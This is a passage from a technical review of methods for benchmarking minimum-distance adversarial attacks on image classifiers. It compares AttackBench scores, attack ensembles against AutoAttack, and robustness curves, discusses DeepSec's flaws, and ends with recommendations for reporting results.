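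The ensembles don't always include the attacks that do best alone. DDN, which tied for first place in $L_2$ on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench and led on ImageNet, gets no passes in any of the $L_2$ ensembles. ALMA, whose average is 76.0, gets 1,000 passes in the two smaller ones and 3,000 in the largest. PDPGD is in every $L_0$ ensemble, although it did badly in $L_0$ in AttackBench. These results don't contradict each other, because Scionis and colleagues had replaced one of PDPGD's operations so that it would change fewer pixels, and the two studies used different networks and budgets. An attack's own average was also a weak guide to its value in Marro and Lombardi's pools.

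Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. AutoAttack's averages in this table are calculated from their results for each network.

| Norm | AutoAttack's score | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes | Networks where the larger ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 |
| $L_2$ | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 |
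| $L_\infty$ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack's scores are estimates because it tests one perturbation limit at a time and returns no minimum distances, so it has no complete robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits for each network and connected the results with straight lines. The real curve could run above or below these lines. If it runs below, as robustness curves often do where they flatten out, the lines overstate the area and AutoAttack's score is too low. With only ten points, the error could exceed the 0.3-point difference in $L_\infty$.

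Accuracy at the standard limit needs no interpolation. In $L_2$, the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In $L_1$, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on ten networks. In $L_\infty$, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points better on average. The evidence for the ensembles is therefore strong in $L_2$ and weak in $L_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues point out that this test favors AutoAttack, because they chose their ensembles for the whole curve rather than for one limit.

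The attacks also used different numbers of passes. At the standard limit, AutoAttack used an average of 192 to 7,006 passes per image, depending on the network and norm. It needs few passes on weak models because it stops working on an image once it has found an error. The largest ensemble can use 12,000 passes per image, but it measures the whole curve, and AutoAttack would have to run at many limits to do the same.

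The small ensemble can save work when someone wants to know whether a new defense improves on an old one. In an example from Scionis and colleagues, the new defense's $L_\infty$ curve after 4,000 passes already lies entirely below the old defense's curve from the 12,000-pass ensemble. More passes can only lower the new curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting the new defense at that point. The old curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it too, but the gap is so large that a reversal is unlikely. At 8/255, the old defense keeps 66.7% accuracy and the new one 36.0%.

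### The reference can be wrong, and it can move

The main objection to all these scores is that nobody knows how far the pool distance is from the true minimum. If every attack in the pool fails to find the same closer adversarial example, the pool distance is too large and every attack scores too high. An attack that is alone in its pool scores 100 however bad it is.

The $L_0$ results in AttackBench come fairly close to this. The pool contained six implementations of five attacks, and σ-zero was far ahead of the others, scoring 99.8 on ImageNet while the next best attack scored 87.5. σ-zero must have set the pool distance, or come very close to it, on almost every image. Its score therefore shows that it beat the other four attacks, but is almost no evidence that it finds minimum distances. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero and DDN, so a ranking by an independent group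 would be useful.

Attacks are especially likely to fail together when a defense masks its gradients. On the AttackBench network that obscures gradients, one version of APGD scored 95.8 in $L_2$, almost as high as on the undefended network. That score can't show whether the same bad gradients had weakened all the attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't faithfully evaluate such defenses, because every attack in it relies on gradients.

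Shirian and colleagues found direct evidence that good attacks miss many adversarial examples, even on ordinary networks. They added a cap on the change to any single pixel value to the ordinary $L_1$ limit. Every example that meets both limits also meets the $L_1$ limit alone, so a perfect attack could never do better with the cap than without it. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, however, adding the cap raised APGD's success rate at an $L_1$ limit of 20 from 63.5% to 78.8%. The ordinary search must therefore have missed adversarial examples on at least 122 of the 800 images. More computing did not fully solve the problem, since in the 700-image audit five runs without a cap still failed on 18 images where at least one of five capped runs succeeded.

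A pool that included both searches would count those examples. Adding attacks improves the reference in this way, but it also changes the scores of attacks that nobody has rerun. Suppose a new attack finds the true minimum on inputs 3 and 5 of the original ten. The mean pool distance falls from 5.58 to 5.50, and the scores of A, B and C fall to 0.900, 0.733 and 0.800. The ranking stays the same because all three scores shrink by the same factor.

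The ranking on a single network can change only if the new attack lowers $L$. Suppose the distance of 100 on the eleventh input was only the best that A, B and C could find, and a new attack finds an example at 10. That one example lowers $L$ from 100 to 10, and the scores of A, B and C return to 0.916, 0.747 and 0.814, with C ahead of B again.

A new attack can change rankings even more easily when scores are averaged over several networks. DDN and APGD are tied in $L_2$, with DDN ahead on the certified network. If a new attack found closer examples on that network but left its $L$ unchanged, both attacks' scores there would shrink by the same factor. DDN would lose more points because its score there is higher, so APGD would take the overall lead.

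Scionis and colleagues rate defenses on a similar relative scale, and their reference can also mislead. They divide the area under a defense's robustness curve by the area for an imaginary defense whose distance on each image is the largest of any defense in the comparison. In $L_0$, the rating of one CIFAR-10 defense rose from 60.8 to 64.6 when the ensemble's budget grew from 4,000 to 12,000 passes. The defense did not look more robust in absolute terms, because extra passes can only reduce the measured distances. Its rating rose because the imaginary defense's distances fell by a larger proportion.

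The two teams answer the objection differently. Cinà and colleagues argue that more than 100 implementations give the best available estimate of the minimum, whereas earlier comparisons used far fewer attacks and did not combine them. When someone submits a new attack, AttackBench updates the pool distances and recalculates every score from stored results. This keeps the current ranking consistent, but scores from different years are not comparable.

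Scionis and colleagues agree that their reference is only an empirical estimate that depends on the pool. They respond by fixing the pool and publishing it, so that everyone measures new defenses against the same standard. This makes results comparable over time, but it doesn't bring the reference any closer to the true minimum. If a later attack beats the fixed pool, its score can exceed 100, which shows that the old reference was weak. Scionis and colleagues also note that anyone can extend the pool with attacks that don't use gradients, since the method needs only a distance for each image and a common measure of computation.

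## Why the measures disagree and what to report together

If one attack gets at least as close as another on every input, it hardly matters which measure we use. Call the attacks P and Q, with distances $p_i\le q_i$ on every input $i$, and count each failure as an infinite distance. Then:

- P's mean distance is no larger than Q's, because no term in its sum is larger.
- P's success rate is at least as high at every limit, because $q_i\le\varepsilon$ implies $p_i\le\varepsilon$.
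- P's optimal share is at least as high at every tolerance, because $p_i$ is within the tolerance of the minimum whenever $q_i$ is.

The same argument works for the median and for AttackBench's score. So if two of these measures rank two attacks in opposite orders, each attack must have found a closer adversarial example than the other on at least one input.

A single input can put one attack ahead on several measures. C comes closer than A only on input 6, where it returns a distance of 6.5 and A returns 6.6. That difference of 0.1 gives C a lower median, a higher success rate at a limit of 6.5 and a higher count within 0.5 units of the minimum. Without it, the two attacks would tie on all three measures.

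C would still have the lower mean over successes, 4.02 against 6.05, because that mean leaves out its four failures. The argument above doesn't hold when failures are left out, since an attack can then improve its score by failing on hard inputs. Assigning failures a penalty smaller than the distances other attacks found on those inputs has the same effect.

Marro and Lombardi used $R^2$ to measure how well a straight line predicts the minima from an attack's distances. It doesn't follow the rule either. Suppose someone improves A so that it finds the exact minimum on inputs 1 to 5 and still returns 1.1 times the minimum on the rest. The new version is never worse than A, but its $R^2$ falls below 1 because one straight line no longer fits all the inputs.

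### Equal curves, different numbers of optima

The robustness curve and the optimal share carry different information. Take two more invented attacks, D and E, on three inputs:

| Input | Minimum distance | Attack D | Attack E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sorted by size, both attacks' distances are 2, 3 and 3, so the attacks have the same robustness curve, success rate at every limit, mean (2.67) and median (3). In a pool of these two attacks, both have an AttackBench score of 0.5. But D reaches the minimum on one input and E on two.

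A curve shows how many distances lie within each limit, but not which inputs they belong to. Counting optima requires comparing each distance with the minimum for the same input. Drawing the curve of the true minima next to the attack's curve doesn't help, because that curve is also the same for D and E. The mean of ratios does differ, at 1.5 for D and 1.67 for E, but it ranks them in the opposite order from the count.

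The count doesn't determine the curve either, because it ignores the size of the misses.

A small average excess distance limits how many inputs can be far above their minimum. Excess distances are never negative, so if the average excess is $e$, at most a fraction $e/t$ of the inputs can be $t$ or more above their minimum. With an average excess of 0.05, for example, at most 10% of the inputs can be 0.5 or more above their minimum. Finding the exact minimum on most inputs does not limit the average excess in the same way. An attack that finds it on 99% of inputs can still have an arbitrarily large average excess because of the other 1%.

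### Crossings in published comparisons

The ranking of real attacks often changes with the perturbation limit. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split known attacks into parts, such as the loss and the rule for taking steps, and recombined them into 576 attacks. None gave the lowest model accuracy at every perturbation limit.

In Sheatsley and colleagues' MNIST results, two measures disagree sharply about DeepFool and a related attack, FAB. Both attacks removed most of the network's accuracy at very small $L_2$ distances, so their curves of accuracy against distance fell almost vertically. But neither brought accuracy below 1%, so when attacks were ranked by the distance needed to do that, both scored infinity and placed behind 88 others. That distance is the 99th percentile of an attack's distances, so a few resistant digits can determine it, while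 the same digits barely change the area under the curve. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the 1% criterion is too crude and rank attacks by area instead. The infinite score is still useful to someone who needs an attack that always succeeds, because it shows that these two sometimes fail.

In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared BIM with a version that uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On CIFAR-10, the momentum version had the higher success rate at small $L_2$ limits, but BIM overtook it when both rates were close to 100%. Two teams could therefore run both attacks correctly at different limits and report opposite winners. Wu and colleagues also surveyed 24 papers that introduced attacks. All 24 compared attacks at one or a few chosen points, and only half also plotted curves.

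### Which measure for which purpose

A developer who claims that a model withstands $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5 needs the attack success rate at 1.5. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an adversarial example outside the stated limit, or in another norm, may be interesting but doesn't refute the claim.

For this purpose, we should combine the attacks input by input and count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. At a limit of 8, A leaves three of the ten inputs correctly classified, and B and C leave four each. Together they leave only inputs 9 and 10, the two that are actually robust at that limit. Averaging the three counts would give 3.7 robust inputs, but that describes an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random, which no sensible attacker would do.

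An attack's past scores are only a starting point when the defense is new. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes tests of 13 defenses, each with attacks built for it. Building most of these attacks involved finding a loss on which gradient descent could succeed, choosing a way to minimize it, and revising both after each failed attempt. An attack that ranks first on older models may fail against a new defense but succeed with a different loss.

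To estimate a safety margin, we need to know how close the nearest errors are, especially for the most vulnerable inputs, so the low percentiles of the pool's distances matter more than the mean. Scionis and colleagues similarly warn that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a defense is stronger against small changes or large ones. Random testing can't replace an attack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing an error that occurs once in a billion cases.

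An attack's largest overestimate also matters for a safety margin. Someone relying on B would believe inputs 3 and 5 could withstand any change smaller than 30, when the true limits are 3 and 5. Certified radii help because they are lower bounds on the true limits. A simple upper bound can also reveal some overestimates. The median $L_2$ distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median adversarial distance above 9 would mean the search had failed.

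Adversarial training needs huge numbers of adversarial examples, so the attack has to be fast. The useful measure is the success rate at the perturbation limit used in training, after a given number of passes or seconds. Dong and colleagues plot such a curve against the number of steps or queries, alongside the usual robustness curve. They found that the ranking of defenses could change along the horizontal axis of either curve. Sheatsley and colleagues instead add an attack's running time, multiplied by a weight, to its distance. On MNIST, this changed the ranking of $L_0$ attacks considerably but hardly affected the $L_\infty$ ranking.

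Even a fast, successful attack may be bad for training. A network can learn to resist the attack it trains on, for example by masking its gradients, without becoming more robust. The final test of an attack used for training is therefore how robust the trained network is against a different, stronger attack.

The optimal share and the distribution of excess distances are the most informative measures for research on the search algorithm. In Marro and Lombardi's MNIST test, Brendel-Bethge came within 1/255 of the minimum most often, while BIM had the lowest average excess. A developer could conclude that Brendel-Bethge needs a way to avoid its occasional large misses. BIM misses more often but by less, so it may benefit more from a better final search near the border between labels.

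### What to report

Few papers can foresee every purpose their readers will have, so they should publish enough for readers to calculate other measures. A comparison of attacks should include:

1. **The distance for every input and attack**, in a downloadable file, with the norm and whether the model classified the unaltered input correctly.
2. **The number of failures**, with crashes listed separately from searches that ran to the end.
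3. **The robustness curve**, extended until it reaches zero or stays flat because of failures.
4. **The median, 90th percentile and maximum of the excess distance**, measured from proven minima if possible and otherwise from the smallest distances in a stated pool.
5. **The optimal share**, with its tolerance and the number of inputs for which the solver proved a minimum.
6. **Paired comparisons**, meaning the number of inputs on which each attack came closer, and a confidence interval for the difference in the main measure.
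7. **The query budget**, with running times, settings and the number of random starts.

Without proven minima, a pool can give only an upper bound on the optimal share in item 5.

The statistical test for item 6 should match the measure. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a search method for problems where each query is expensive, pairs the competing methods by run and uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size, then compares the rank totals in each direction. A is closer than B in two cases, which have the largest differences and get ranks 9 and 10, for a total of 19. B is closer in the other eight, which get ranks 1 to 8, for a total of 36. The rank totals therefore favor B, although A has a much lower mean. Neither lead is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.43.

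The budget in item 7 needs more than one number, because an attack that makes few queries can still be slow. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing language models, records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations separately. It also separates the resources used to search for an attack from those used to sample the model's responses.

Here is a short report for the invented attacks, assuming that each had 1,000 passes per input and that a solver proved all ten minima:

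| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Errors found within 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 |
| Median excess | 10% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 90th percentile of excess | 10% | 500% | failure |
| Largest excess | 10% | 900% | failure |
| Within 1% of the minimum | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 95% interval for that share | 0% to 31% | 44% to 97% | 0% to 31% |
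| Inputs on which it beats A | | 8 | 1 |
| Inputs on which it beats B | 2 | | 2 |
| Inputs on which it beats C | 8 | 8 | |

The full report would also include the table of distances from the first section. A is a better choice than C for almost any purpose, since C's only advantage is 0.1 units on one input. B is better than A for finding exact minima, but A is safer for estimating margins because its estimates are never more than 10% too high.

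Ten inputs are too few to estimate even the difference between the means reliably. B's mean is 4.65 higher than A's, but the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 12.6. Inputs 3 and 5 cause nearly all of that uncertainty, so anyone repeating the comparison should look at them first.

### DeepSec and the limits of more numbers

Adding measures doesn't help if the attacks are faulty. DeepSec, a platform Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, scored 16 attacks with ten measures and 13 defenses with five. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that the results were still badly misleading.

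The most basic problem was the code. DeepSec's version of the fast gradient method had a success rate of 30.4% on an MNIST model at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. This gap is hard to explain without a fault in the code. DeepSec also reported 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had reported 100%, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier work may have used a different network.

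DeepSec also created its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones. This measures how well the examples transfer between models, but not how well a defense resists an attacker who targets it directly.

The report recommended above would also have made some of the other problems visible. In one DeepSec comparison, a single-step attack had a success rate of 39% against an adversarially trained model, while the stronger, iterative version had only 16.3%. But DeepSec had tested each attack only on the images that already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for the single-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one. The single-step attack therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative attack on 163. In a file of results for each input, the single-step attack's column would have been blank for the 866 images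 left out of its test.

Another fault, which a robustness curve would have exposed, is that one MNIST attack succeeded less often at a perturbation limit of 0.6 than at 0.2. Repeated runs would have shown the noise in the success rates. When Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If two attacks both vary that much, their success rates in single runs have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant.

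But none of the recommended measures would have identified the faulty fast gradient code. A faulty implementation still produces valid adversarial examples, but fewer or more distant ones, so its results look like those of a weak attack or a robust model. The only way to detect the fault is to run the original code on the same inputs and compare the results. Carlini examined four of DeepSec's attack implementations and one of its defenses, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

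### One score or several

Someone choosing among a hundred implementations needs a single score to rank them by. *Evaluating the Evaluators* presents AttackBench's ranking as a way to find attacks that are reliable and efficient. Scionis and colleagues also needed a single score to build their ensembles automatically.

Choosing a score in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. A, B and C each come first on at least one measure in this comparison, so three papers could each present a different winner using only accurate numbers. Reporting only curves leaves the same freedom, because there is no obvious winner when curves cross. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the curve over a stated range. They also let each attack use its best settings in each part of the range. This shows what an attack can do when an expert tunes it, but it favors attacks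 whose developers tried more settings.

The argument against a single score is that it suits only one purpose. The area under the curve, for example, gives every limit equal weight, which is wrong for a system with a fixed limit. No score based on the curve can distinguish D from E, however we weight the limits.

Combining norms in one score is worse, because an average would hide a defense's weakness in some of them. In the ratings by Scionis and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 defense ranks first of 20 in $L_\infty$ but 16th in $L_2$, 14th in $L_1$ and 13th in $L_0$. Carlini made the same objection to DeepSec, whose average in effect assumed an attacker who uses $L_\infty$ 50% of the time, $L_2$ 45% and $L_0$ 5%.

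The best compromise for a benchmark is to report one score per norm, chosen before the tests, together with the distances for every input. For 102 implementations and 10,000 images, that is about a million distances per network, or roughly four megabytes. Readers can then check whether the higher-ranked attack is ahead along the whole curve. If the curves cross, they can choose the attack that is better at the limits they care about.

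### How this compares with published guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is mainly a guide to testing defenses, but it agrees with much of the list above. It recommends reporting the curve, combining results input by input, giving full attack settings, and releasing code and models. If there is room for only one number from an attack without a distance limit, it suggests the mean or median distance.

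The guide also recommends a short table of different attacks, each carefully adapted to the defense, instead of a large table of similar ones such as BIM and PGD. Researchers can still publish every distance if they put the full list in a file and show only the attacks that matter in the paper.

The guide recommends checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing if the success rate rises. This works well for an attack like C, whose failures may disappear with more steps. But it wouldn't reveal B's problem, because B's distances on inputs 3 and 5 could stay at 30 however long it runs. Random starts may help, and the guide reports that using at least ten has worked well in earlier studies.

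The main addition here is the use of proven minima to score attacks. The guide recommends proofs where possible, but for establishing lower bounds on a defense's robustness. Attack developers should also test their methods on networks small enough for a solver and report the share of inputs on which the attack finds the proven minimum distance. A low share reveals a fault in the search that comparison with a pool of attacks might miss.

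*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns readers not to treat its checklist as proof of a sound evaluation, because a useless defense could meet every item and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 failed to meet them all. It also estimates that only one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Publishing the distances for each input would make re-testing easier, because researchers could start with the inputs on which the original attacks disagreed most.
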